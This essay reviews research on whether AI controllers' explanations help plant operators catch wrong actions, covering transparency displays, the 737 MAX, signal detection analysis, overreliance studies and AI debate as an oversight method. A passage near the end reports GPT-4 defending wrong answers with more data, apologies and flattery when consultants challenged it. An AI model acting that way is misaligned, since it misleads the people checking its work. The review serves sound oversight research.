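Skraaning and colleagues collected the tests of this model, which mostly used military tasks such as supervising uninhabited vehicles. Performance sometimes improved as the display added levels, but sometimes did not follow the predicted trend. Effects on workload were weak or limited to some of its dimensions. Trust rose convincingly in some tests, but in others only in particular blocks of the data. Few tests reported on situation awareness, meaning how well people grasp what is happening and what will come next. It improved slightly in one test and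 not at all in another.

The tests also differed in what they put at each level. Some interfaces placed the same kind of information at different levels, even when they came from the laboratory that developed the model, so the results don't always apply to the same design. The review called it "premature" to accept the model as verified or validated. In 2020, a designer could reasonably use the three levels as a checklist of what to include, but there was no proof that adding them would improve decisions.

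Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, which reports three experiments with licensed nuclear crews in full-scope simulators. In the first two, the displays showed what local automation (interlocks, protections, automatic programs and the controllers of single components) was doing. Both experiments appeared to confirm that transparency improves performance. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and dedicated displays showed its activity, but the benefits did not appear.

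A controller that sets many generators or valves at once is probably closer to the automation in the third experiment. Its actions affect many parts of the plant, so an operator cannot judge them from one component. The dedicated displays may also have contributed, if they drew attention away from the plant. The review by Skraaning and colleagues cites a 2009 Halden experiment as evidence that transparency can overload operators and distract them from their core tasks. A separate panel of explanations could well have the same effect.

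Skraaning and Jamieson also worked on Lau and colleagues' study, so much of this nuclear evidence comes from one group of researchers. However, they have published results against the designs as well as for them.

### Automation out of sight on the Boeing 737 MAX

Skraaning and colleagues use the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of the harm that hiding automation can cause. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply during take-off and risk a stall. Boeing wanted the new model to handle like the old one because training pilots on a new aircraft is expensive, so it added software, known as MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle.

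Boeing assumed that MCAS would work reliably in the background. It left the system out of the crew manual and the training for pilots moving to the new model. Early in the design it had considered a light to warn of an MCAS failure, but later merged this with the failure light of an existing system. The minutes of one meeting include a warning that if Boeing presented MCAS as new, "there may be a greater certification and training impact".

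In both fatal accidents, Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a faulty sensor gave a false angle reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots struggled against the system without being able to see what it was doing or what it would do next. Everyone on board both aircraft died. Skraaning and colleagues estimate that grounding the fleet cost Boeing around 19 billion dollars.

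A written reason might have helped the pilots, but not enough. The message "Nose lowered because the angle is too steep" would have let the pilots identify which system was acting. It would have accurately described why MCAS acted, but it would also have repeated the false reading. Showing the readings from the aircraft's two angle sensors side by side would have given the pilots grounds to reject the stated reason.

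Hidden automation can also save lives. Electronic stability control corrects skids in cars, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to explain each correction to the driver. They suggest that hiding MCAS might have been safe if it had acted only when several sensors agreed. A control room display could likewise omit routine control moves while independent measurements agree. If the measurements disagree, the display should show this before the controller acts on any of them.

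### Recommendations in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Amazu and colleagues tested AI recommendations in a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. The 92 participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some doctoral candidates, professors and more experienced engineers. They were split into four equal groups.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI recommendations |
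|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All white | Paper | No |
| 2 | Coloured by priority | Paper | No |
| 3 | Coloured by priority | On screen | No |
| 4 | Coloured by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each participant dealt with three fault scenarios, which lasted 15 to 18 minutes each. In the first, the pressure control of the methanol tank failed, and participants had to set a nitrogen valve by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply itself failed and the backup started slowly. In the third, a temperature control failed, many alarms went off, and the reactor could overheat.

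Group 4's recommendations appeared in a box below the on-screen procedures. A probabilistic model, built from expert knowledge, identified the fault and picked the relevant steps. If a step needed a number, such as a valve opening, a controller trained by reinforcement learning supplied it. As a simple check, the box displayed the number only if it fell within the probabilistic model's interval of reasonable values, and otherwise displayed just the interval.

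The AI box made no significant difference to how well participants felt the procedures supported them. On a five-point scale, groups 3 and 4 gave average ratings of 4.23 and 4.26 in the first scenario, and 3.32 and 3.10 in the third. Alarm colours appeared to matter far more. In the first scenario, group 1 rated its support for telling urgent alarms apart at 2.81, while group 2 rated its own at 4.38. But group 1 was rating a feature it didn't have, so the low score is weak evidence of how well anyone performed.

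Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, compared performance with and without the recommendations, using 47 participants who apparently came from groups 3 and 4. On average, those with AI reacted sooner, brought the plant back to normal faster, reported less workload, set off fewer alarms and opened fewer mimics. Their settings were also closer to the values experts had prescribed, which is unsurprising because the box supplies a number. They scored higher on overall performance, but the researchers classified this by recovery time, so the result largely reflects their faster recovery.

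The AI made people faster, but the consequences for the plant, which could include a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups.

Participants with AI also scored lower on situation awareness, although the paper's abstract claims an improvement. Both scores are hard to interpret. One comes from a questionnaire, and the formula printed in the paper subtracts the supply of attention from the demands of the task, so the score would fall if the task simply became easier. The other comes from questions that researchers asked participants while they worked. They asked people without AI why an alarm had gone off, but the questions for the AI group included "What was the suggestion on?" Some AI users also got their first question as early as the second minute, while many other participants got theirs at about the sixth.

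This also affects Abbas and colleagues' finding that participants who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions were more aware. If the questions were about the suggestions, people who paid attention to the suggestions would score higher. To compare the groups fairly, researchers would have to ask everyone the same questions about the plant.

Eye tracking showed that during critical alarms, participants with AI looked more at the recommendation than at the procedures. In *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2025) analysed 41 participants and found that pupils were 5 to 9 per cent smaller with AI (p = 0.003). Pulse, skin temperature and skin conductance did not differ significantly. Smaller pupils usually mean less mental effort, which fits the lower workload ratings. But a measure of effort does not show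 whether the AI relieved people of searching or of thinking, and pupil size also depends on the brightness of what a person is looking at.

In their follow-up, Amazu and colleagues report that many participants made little use of the AI's recommendations. Many preferred the on-screen procedures, and some turned to the AI only when they had no time to read the procedures. Several didn't notice a suggestion straight away, and others skipped crucial steps in one. The suggestions and the procedures largely repeated each other, but they sometimes seemed to conflict when people tried to follow both. Participants who met such a conflict stopped using the AI.

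If the AI had been wrong, stopping would have been the right response. But the researchers treated its suggestions as optimal and counted departures from them as errors. The experiment therefore shows how people used good advice, but not whether they would have refused bad advice. It does suggest that careless wording creates false conflicts, and operators who see enough of these may learn to ignore real ones.

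### Deciding what to draw and what to write

None of these experiments combined the two approaches. Lau and colleagues tested drawings without justifications, and Amazu and colleagues tested written recommendations beside ordinary mimics and graphs. The division of work below is therefore a proposal.

A designer should draw whatever the operator has to compare. For the five-generator plan, this means a bar for each line that will be close to its limit, marked with the current flow, the flow after the action and the limit. A program should choose these lines from a simulation of the whole grid, independently of the system that writes the text. Otherwise, a text about line 1 could bring up only the bar for line 1, and the operator would see the claim confirmed without seeing line 2.

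Words are better than a drawing for explaining why the controller acted, what alternative exists, and what the controller cannot measure, such as a repair in progress. The text should also give the time by which a result should appear. Amazu and colleagues found that instructions to wait without a stated duration did little to help participants, who were tempted to react at once. They recommend giving exact times and using the same names and number of decimal places in the text as on the display.

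Each sentence of the explanation should link to the data that could prove it wrong. When the operator selects a sentence, the display could highlight the matching bar or trend in place, without opening a new window.

| Sentence | What the display highlights | What would refute the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| "Line 1 carries 530 MW" | The meter reading, the estimated flow and the balance at the substation | The two values differ, or the balance doesn't close |
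| "Line 1 will fall to 495 MW within ten minutes" | The predicted trend, with the actual flow drawn over it | The flow stays above the predicted curve |
| "Line 2 will rise to 303 MW, over its limit of 300" | The bar for line 2 with its limit | A separate simulation gives a flow below 300 |
| "Moving 15 MW from unit 3 to unit 5 keeps both lines within their limits" | A second set of bars, at 499 and 298.5 MW | Either bar, or any other line, passes its limit |
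| "Units 1 and 2 were lowered because of line 1" | The controller's output with the overload removed | The controller still lowers both units |

The last sentence depends on a calculation that most operators would never look at during a shift. That sentence can go in a separate view for engineers or be left out.

Links would also save time. If a link brought each number into view in one second instead of four, reading and checking a 60-word text with five numbers would take 20 seconds instead of 35. These are estimates, and an operator who checks faster may check less carefully.

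Amazu and colleagues recommend that operators form their own judgement first and open the AI's suggestion only if they need it. This could make operators less likely to accept a bad action out of habit, but it could also delay a warning, and participants already overlooked suggestions on the screen. One compromise is to show the bars and limits as soon as the controller proposes an action, and the text on request.

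The buttons for approving and refusing need to be designed as carefully as the text. In the formaldehyde plant, the buttons for closing a mimic and shutting down the plant were both blue, and one participant pressed the emergency shutdown while trying to close a mimic.

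## Whether explanations help people refuse wrong advice

Amazu and colleagues treated the AI's advice in the formaldehyde plant as correct throughout, so their participants never had wrong advice to refuse. Other researchers have mixed wrong recommendations with right ones and measured how people responded to each. Most participants in these studies were students or paid online workers, though a few studies recruited professionals.

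### Sensitivity and bias

The hit rate is the share of right recommendations that people accept. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that they refuse. Overreliance means accepting wrong advice that one could have refused. An explanation can raise the hit rate by making people more willing to accept any recommendation, so neither rate means much without the other.

Signal detection theory combines them. It assumes that every recommendation leaves a person with an impression of how sound it is, and that the person accepts those that pass some threshold. Right recommendations make a better impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages. Bias, written c, is the position of the threshold. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong recommendations accepted,

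d′ = z(H) − z(F),

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ],

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent becomes about 1, and 16 per cent about −1. Someone who can't tell right advice from wrong has a d′ of 0. A negative c means that the person leans towards accepting.

Suppose operators judge 400 recommended actions, of which 300 are right and 100 are wrong, first without an explanation and then with one. (The numbers are invented.)

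| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted, of 300 | 240 (80%) | 270 (90%) |
| Wrong actions accepted, of 100 | 40 (40%) | 57 (57%) |
| Wrong actions refused, of 100 | 60 (60%) | 43 (43%) |
| Correct decisions, of 400 | 300 (75%) | 313 (78%) |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Bias, c | −0.29 | −0.73 |

Overall accuracy rises from 75 to 78 per cent, but the operators also accept 57 wrong actions instead of 40. They are no better at telling right actions from wrong ones. Accuracy rises because they accept more of the advice, and most of it is right. An operator who accepted everything would also have scored 75 per cent.

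The explanation leads people to accept 30 more right actions and 17 more wrong ones, so it does harm on balance if accepting a wrong action is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as refusing a right one. In a plant, refusing a right action may mean an hour of slightly less efficient running, while accepting a wrong one can shut down a unit.

Overall accuracy becomes even more misleading as the controller improves. If the advice were right 95 per cent of the time and operators accepted right advice and refused wrong advice at the same rates as before, explanations would raise accuracy from 79 to 88 per cent, even though they would cut the share of wrong actions refused from 60 to 43 per cent.

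An explanation that helped people detect wrong advice might leave the hit rate at 80 per cent and cut the share of wrong actions accepted from 40 to 20 per cent. Sensitivity would then rise from 1.1 to 1.7. But if the advice were right 75 per cent of the time, overall accuracy would be 80 per cent, only two points higher than with the explanation that merely persuaded people.

### Explanations that raised acceptance

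*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested the common expectation that written explanations let people judge advice by its logic instead of by whether it matches their intuition. People followed right advice in 74.6 per cent of cases with explanations and 69.9 per cent without, a statistically significant difference. They overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Calculated from these averages, d′ was about 0.3 with or without explanations, so people could hardly tell right advice from wrong in either case.

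The result for wrong advice is less certain than the one for right advice. The confidence interval for how often people with explanations overrode wrong advice runs from roughly 32 to 44 per cent, so the study could have missed a moderate benefit or harm.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, cite earlier findings that people given long written explanations tend to believe the plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. In their own experiments, laypeople answered school science questions and doctors diagnosed synthetic patients. Participants gave an answer, saw a simulated AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Afterward they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Some groups also saw an explanation of three or four sentences, written by GPT-4o, with every recommendation. Doctors who saw these explanations made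 less accurate final decisions than doctors who saw none.

More time and access to independent sources might help people refuse wrong advice. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 British freelancers both. The participants answered 48 questions over several weeks, on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation of the constructed language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants first estimated the probability of each. They then read an answer by GPT-4, which they knew was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and spent about 20 minutes researching the answer online. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, to guide their research.

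GPT-4's answers were right 75 per cent of the time. The participants were right 74 per cent of the time without the guidance and 73 per cent with it, so on average they would have done as well by accepting every answer. After the research, their confidence in the model's answer rose even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. This suggests they had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but not enough to be more accurate than the model.

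Participants' accounts suggest why. One participant found "no information which specifically disputed" a wrong answer and concluded that it must be correct. Subject experts judged only 39 per cent of the guiding questions for the wrong answers likely to lead a layperson towards the truth. The other questions may have led participants to accurate but irrelevant facts.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who chatted with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who sent fewer messages were more often right, and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy can produce more correct answers than either the person or the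 model alone, even if nobody finds a mistake in the model's reasoning. The correlation doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because hard questions also lead to longer conversations. But an operator could easily behave this way with a controller, overruling it on familiar equipment and accepting whatever it proposes for the rest.

### The uninhabited-vehicle experiments

The best evidence that explanations help comes from a military task. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 simulated missions. The vehicles could travel by air, land or water. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. Each mission weighted these factors differently, and conditions such as rain could change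 a vehicle's scores.

An automated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75 per cent of the time. In half the missions, the students saw only how it had weighted the three factors. In the other half, a more transparent display also showed how it had calculated each score and which conditions it had taken into account. This display came close to the full three levels of the transparency model used in human-factors research. When the adviser was wrong, it had overlooked a condition or miscalculated its effect. An overlooked condition appeared as a symbol on the map but was missing from the adviser's bar chart, so students could find the mistake by comparing the two.

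| | Less transparent | More transparent |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice refused | 72% | 73% |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Bias, c | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

Students also reported less workload and more trust with the more transparent display. All the differences in the table were statistically significant except the one for wrong advice.

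This result is better than the invented case of the 400 actions because sensitivity rose. If the display had only made students more willing to agree, the same rise in hits would have lowered their refusal of wrong advice to about 63 per cent, by a rough calculation from the averages. It stayed at 73 per cent because the students also became better at telling right advice from wrong, which offset their greater willingness to agree.

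The rates in the table imply that students chose correctly overall in about 86.5 per cent of missions with the more transparent display and 82.5 per cent with the less transparent one. The adviser alone was right in 75 per cent, and the students had been right in 83 per cent of 20 unaided practice missions. With the more transparent display, then, students and adviser together did better than either alone. Since the unaided missions came first, some of the gain may be due to practice.

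But the second row matters most for an operator who approves control actions, and transparency made no difference to it. Students accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations even when the display contained the evidence against them. They did not seem short of time, since correct decisions took less than half of the 25 seconds allowed.

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft also told about half of the students whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident in each recommendation. Advice labelled highly confident was right 90 per cent of the time, and advice labelled somewhat confident was right 60 per cent of the time. The labels had no overall effect on accuracy. Students refused 74 per cent of wrong recommendations when the adviser was somewhat confident, but only 64 per cent when it was highly confident. A justification that sounds certain could likewise make operators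 less likely to refuse wrong advice, and a language model can sound confident regardless of how reliable the action is.

Earlier experiments with similar tasks found much the same pattern. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft cite two, from 2023 and 2024, in which sensitivity rose with transparency, but mostly because people accepted more of the right advice. In another, by Bhaskara and colleagues (2021), transparency made people refuse less of the wrong advice and lowered their sensitivity, so showing more of the automation's workings can do harm, at least with some displays. *Transparent systems, opaque results* summarises a wider meta-analysis, which found that transparency made people and automation together faster and more accurate but also made people depend more on the automation.

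Reliable automation seems to make wrong advice harder to catch. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 students and other volunteers up to 60 seconds for each of 120 missions. The automated adviser was reliable in 65 per cent of missions for some participants and 90 per cent for others. Everyone saw the adviser's final scores, and the more transparent display also showed how it had calculated them. With that display, the hit rate rose from 88 to 94 per cent, but the correct rejection rate did not change significantly. A hit in this experiment also required participants to judge correctly whether the adviser's information was accurate.

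With the fuller display, participants refused 76 per cent of wrong recommendations from the less reliable adviser and 65 per cent from the more reliable one. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people examined the display less closely when the adviser was usually right. The evidence for this difference is moderate. It came from a planned comparison, but the overall interaction between reliability and transparency was not significant, and people with the more reliable adviser saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each. The result is still worrying for control rooms, because a controller that was wrong one time in ten would probably not stay in service for long, and operators may check a more reliable one even less closely.

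In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who could choose how much explanation to see were no more accurate than people given a fixed level. Showing the text beside the bars only on request, as a compromise between displaying and hiding it, may therefore save screen space without improving decisions.

### When checking is cheap

People may accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth the effort. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) argues that people weigh accepting the advice against doing the task themselves or using the explanation to check the advice. In many earlier experiments, checking took about as much effort as doing the task, so people who wanted to avoid the task would also want to avoid checking. For example, reading an explanation of an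 answer about a passage could take as much effort as reading the passage.

In five studies, 731 participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted wrong advice equally often with and without an explanation. As the mazes became harder, explanations led people to accept wrong advice less often, because checking the AI's answer was much easier than solving the maze. Explanations that were easier to follow had a larger effect. People also accepted wrong advice less often when they could earn more for a correct answer. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand or that came with harder mazes.

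The maze study by Vasconcelos and colleagues is the clearest evidence in favour of explanations, because explanations made people accept wrong advice less often. The study also varied how hard the advice was to check, so its result is unlike Fok and Weld's, which relied on sorting old experiments by hand. But a maze has a definite answer and is fully visible, so people can check a route by looking at it, whereas an operator might have to trust a forecast.

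A simple inequality captures the argument. Checking an action is worthwhile if

q × r × L > C,

where q is the chance that the action is wrong, r is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake, L is the loss from accepting a wrong action, and C is the cost of checking. Clearer explanations lower C, and the bonus for correct answers raised L. A more reliable adviser lowers q, which would explain why Gegoff and colleagues' participants caught fewer of its mistakes.

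Suppose checking an action takes 20 seconds and always catches a mistake. If a quarter of the actions are wrong, an operator finds a mistake every 80 seconds of checking on average, compared with every 2,000 seconds, or about 33 minutes, if one in a hundred is wrong. When mistakes are that rare, operators may not read even a very good explanation unless they know that missing a mistake would be serious.

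Fok and Weld also tie the value of an explanation to how easily people can check the advice, but they argue that most tasks don't allow easy checking, whatever the method of explanation. They distinguish two ways of judging reliance, by outcome and by strategy. If a controller usually makes better decisions than the operator, accepting all its actions may be a sensible strategy, but every wrong action gets through. A plant that keeps a person in the loop to catch wrong actions should judge reliance by outcome.

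The vehicle experiments are a harder test of the verifiability argument than the maze experiments. The more transparent display did not help students refuse wrong advice, even though they could see a missing symbol by comparing two parts of the screen, which seems easy.

Part of the answer may be that checking was harder than it looked. Up to three conditions mattered in each mission, so a student might have to compare several symbols and numbers. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft had also put harmless mistakes into 10 per cent of the right recommendations, so students who found a mistake in the display still had to work out whether it changed the result. But if any failure can be put down to a difficulty in checking that nobody measured, the argument can't be proved wrong. To test it, researchers would have to measure in advance how long checking takes and how often it succeeds, and then predict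 whether an explanation would help.

The kind of mistake may also matter, because people may be better at catching false statements than noticing missing ones. A route that crosses a wall contradicts the maze in front of the reader, while an overlooked rain shower leaves only a gap in the chart. Recchia and colleagues' participants had a similar difficulty when they took the absence of contrary evidence as confirmation. An operator faces the same problem when a sentence mentions line 1 but leaves out line 2. Comparing how often students caught overlooked conditions and miscalculated ones would be a good test of this.

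The verifiability argument therefore still holds, with a qualification. Making a mistake easy to verify seems to help, but the person also needs a reason to check and visible evidence that contradicts the advice. This is another reason to print every overload beside its limit.

The content of the explanation may also matter. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people each decide on eight loan applications with various kinds of help. Feature-importance explanations, which resemble a controller's attributions, did not make people more accurate. Counterfactual explanations did, although people found them harder to understand. However, in this experiment too, the benefit came mainly from people relying more on the AI when it was right.

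Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) propose in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that qualified experts test an AI system's output against established knowledge and real outcomes, instead of using a second model to explain its decisions afterwards. Plants need such tests before they switch a controller on. But a controller with an excellent record can still produce a bad action when a meter fails, and the operator on shift needs some way to judge that action.

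### Deciding before seeing the advice

Amazu and colleagues recommended that operators form their own judgement before opening the AI's suggestion. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, because it makes people think before they can accept a suggestion. Other versions delay the explanation or make people wait before they decide.

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which such prompts reduced the acceptance of both wrong and right advice. Participants did best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. In signal-detection terms, the prompts may mainly have shifted bias towards refusal, whereas explanations often shift it towards acceptance. For the 400 actions, such a prompt might take operators from accepting 90 per cent of right actions and 57 per cent of wrong ones back to 80 and 40 per cent. Overall accuracy would fall by three points, but the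 plant would still be better off if accepting a wrong action does much more harm than refusing a right one.

Making a judgement before seeing the advice doesn't protect people who have little to base it on. The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study all gave a probability before they saw the model's answer, but they knew so little about surgery or Lojban that their first estimates gave them no strong reason to resist it. An operator asked to judge a vector with fifty entries might have the same problem. It could work better to ask the operator a smaller question, such as which line will be closest to its limit after the action.

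Prompts may also work better if they appear only when people trust the AI too much. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments, participants accepted wrong advice most often when they had just rated their trust in the AI at 9 or 10. At those moments, a forced ten-second pause reduced overreliance among laypeople, and a text giving one or two reasons why the recommendation might be wrong reduced it by 10 to 23 per cent among laypeople and doctors. When trust was low, explanations supporting the recommendation reduced the refusal of right advice by 13 to 31 per cent.

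The same texts were less useful when people saw them every time. With an AI that overstated its confidence, laypeople with high trust did worse if they always saw reasons for doubt than if they never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people stop examining a text that always appears. Operators would probably learn to ignore a warning attached to every control action, as they would a frequent false alarm.

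This arrangement would be difficult to run in a control room. The software intervened based on trust ratings that participants gave after every decision. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from behaviour alone, their methods were not accurate enough. Operators could rate their trust at the start of a shift, but trust can change within a few decisions. A simpler rule would ignore trust and require a pause whenever a simulation of the action shows a line or vessel close to its limit.

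### From students to trained operators

Operators could be better or worse than students at refusing wrong advice. They know their plant, so they may recognise a bad action that a student would miss, and they have far more to lose by accepting one. But they have alarms and other tasks to deal with, and their controller is probably right much more often than 75 per cent of the time, which gives them less reason to check each action.

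According to Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, experiments with experts in more realistic settings have generally found that transparency improves performance. The experts included soldiers, people supervising automated driving, ship navigators and nuclear operators. However, Skraaning and Jamieson's third nuclear experiment found no benefit. In many of these experiments, experts supervised automation and stepped in when necessary, rather than accepting or refusing one recommendation at a time, so better performance doesn't show that they refused more wrong advice.

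The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's study judged single recommendations. Unaided, they diagnosed 74 per cent of the cases correctly, and the AI diagnosed 71 per cent correctly. Trust influenced the doctors in both directions despite their training. When the AI disagreed with their first answer, they accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses if their trust was high and 8 per cent if it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses if their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise.

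These figures come from groups of 20 doctors whom Srinivasan and Thomason recruited online, after excluding people whose answers were close to guessing and who might not have been doctors. Each case was a short list of symptoms with four possible diagnoses, and a wrong answer cost the doctor a ten-cent bonus. A mistake with a real patient or a real refinery would have much worse consequences, so people might check more carefully.

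Professionals who do check an AI's advice by questioning the AI itself may find that it keeps defending its answer. Walsh, in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*, describes a study that logged 4,339 prompts from 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, who used GPT-4 to recommend which of a fictitious company's clothing brands it should invest in. When the consultants asked for justification or pointed out inconsistencies, the model first produced more data to support its original answer. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion.

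Walsh's article gives no figures for how often the consultants accepted wrong answers, and GPT-4 is now an old model. The study is still a good reason not to have operators check control actions through a chat window. An operator who asked "Are you sure about line 2?" might receive a longer and more convincing defence of the same mistake. The answer should come from the plant's data or a separate simulation. The researchers likewise recommend checking facts outside the chat.

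The direction of these effects probably carries over to operators better than their size. Trust made both doctors and laypeople more likely to accept wrong advice, and the cost-benefit argument applies to anyone with limited time. But the students and doctors had the advantage of learning after each decision whether the advice had been right. An operator who refuses an action rarely finds out what it would have done. One who accepts a slightly bad action may see the plant run normally for hours and take that as evidence that the controller was right.

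## Having a second system argue against the action

The consultants who questioned GPT-4 about its own recommendation got longer defences of it. An operator might do better with a second AI system that argues against the controller's action. In 2018, Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this approach, called debate, to help people supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge decides between them. In a control room, one system would defend the action, another would argue against it, and the operator would judge.

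Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and the judge can question it but hears no opposing case. An operator who reads only the controller's justification is in much the same position as that judge.

### One flaw is enough to refute a plan

A single violation is enough to refute a plan. The N-1 test covers roughly 250,000 flows in a grid of 500 lines. An opposing system with a simulator can search all of them and report the worst one, so the operator has only one number to check.

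When the opponent finds no flaw, that is also evidence that the action is sound. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 proposed actions are bad, that the opponent finds a real flaw in 9 of them, and that the operator correctly rejects every false objection. Then 91 actions go through, and one of them is bad. If the opponent finds flaws in only 5 of the 10, then 95 actions go through, and 5 of them are bad. The operator can't tell these two opponents apart when neither objects, so engineers have to measure how well an opponent searches before anyone relies on it.

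The 2018 proposal was also meant to improve the proposer. A system that loses in training whenever its opponent exposes a false claim has an incentive to make claims that hold up. That incentive disappears if the controller is an optimiser that nobody trains on the results of debates. The opponent can still help to stop a bad action, but the controller will propose it again when the same conditions recur.

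If designers reward the second system for every objection, it will object to everything, and operators will soon ignore it. The designers should reward only objections that a check confirms, and leave the system free to agree when it finds no flaw.

### An action vector has no opposite

Debate experiments nearly always use questions with two possible answers, so each system defends one. An action vector has many alternatives. If five generators can each change by −50 to +50 megawatts in steps of 5, and the changes must add up to zero, there are 116,601 possible plans.

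A plan's literal opposite, made by reversing every sign, is a useless rival. In the five-generator example, where the controller relieves line 1 and overloads line 2, the reversed plan would raise line 1 from 530 to 564.75 megawatts against a limit of 500. The controller's plan would win that debate easily, and the operator would learn nothing about the overload on line 2.

A designer therefore has to reduce the dispute to a question with few answers.

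| Form of the dispute | What the operator decides | What can settle it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse | Whether to carry out the action | The operator's overall judgement | Refusing may be worse than a flawed action |
| This action or a named alternative | Which of two vectors is better | A simulation of both | Both may be bad |
| One claim about one limit | Whether, say, line 2 stays below 300 MW | One number from a simulation | The claim may be true but unimportant |

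Arguing over whether to accept or refuse the action is the simplest form, and it matches the buttons on the operator's screen. But it treats refusal as a neutral choice. Refusing the controller's plan leaves line 1 at 106 per cent of its limit, while accepting it takes line 2 to 101 per cent. The proposer can truthfully argue that accepting is better than refusing, and the operator may never hear that a third plan avoids both overloads.

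The second system's objections are more useful if it must propose an alternative instead of only criticizing the action, but it then has to solve part of the control problem itself. It can also choose a comparison that favors its alternative, such as a plan that looks better on lines 1 and 2 but overloads a line that nobody has mentioned.

A claim about one limit is much easier to judge, because a program can compute whether it is true. The opponent should choose the claim, since picking the plan's weakest point helps its case. If the proposer chose, the dispute could be about line 1, where the controller's plan does well.

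The forms work best together. The opponent first disputes one limit, which a simulation can settle. If the objection holds, the opponent names an alternative, and the operator compares the two plans. After these steps, the operator decides whether to accept, change or refuse the action.

### The five generators in dispute

The controller plans to change the five units by −40, −25, +30, +20 and +15 MW. The opponent can argue against this plan in two sentences: "Line 2 will carry 303 MW, over its limit of 300 MW. Changing the five units by −45, −25, +15, +10 and +45 MW instead brings line 1 to 498.25 MW and line 2 to 296.75 MW."

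With the same sensitivities as before, the alternative changes the flows by

line 1: −22.5 − 7.5 − 3 − 1 + 2.25 = −31.75 MW,

line 2: −2.25 − 2.5 + 6 + 3 + 4.5 = +8.75 MW.

The changes in output add up to zero, and both lines end within their limits. The operator can check the line limits with one power-flow run on the opponent's vector, without having to decide which system argued better. A run on the controller's vector confirms the 303 megawatts if the control room hasn't already computed it. Under the N-1 test, each plan also needs a separate run for the loss of each line.

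The proposer may still have a fair reply. Line 1 needs 30 megawatts of relief, and the opponent's plan provides 31.75. If the sensitivities overstate the effect by 6 per cent, line 1 stays slightly over its limit. The controller's plan could tolerate an error of almost 16 per cent. The opponent's plan also raises unit 5 by 45 megawatts, close to the most it can change in one step. The power-flow run doesn't show how much margin is enough, so the operator has to weigh a small but certain overload on line 2 against a thin margin on line 1, which is a much better question than whether lowering units 1 and 2 relieves line 1.

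### What debate did for human judges

Most interest in debate between language models goes back to results from 2024. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had human judges answer questions about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. Two models that had the story argued for different answers over three rounds, in at most 900 words altogether, and a program marked which of their quotations appeared in the text. The judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, 78 per cent after a consultancy, in which a single model argued for one answer, and 60 per cent without help.

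In further tests with language models as judges, the judge reached the right answer more often when debaters were more persuasive, but less often when consultants, which argue unopposed, were more persuasive. If the same holds in control rooms, a justification shown without a counterargument is more dangerous when the system writing it is more persuasive.

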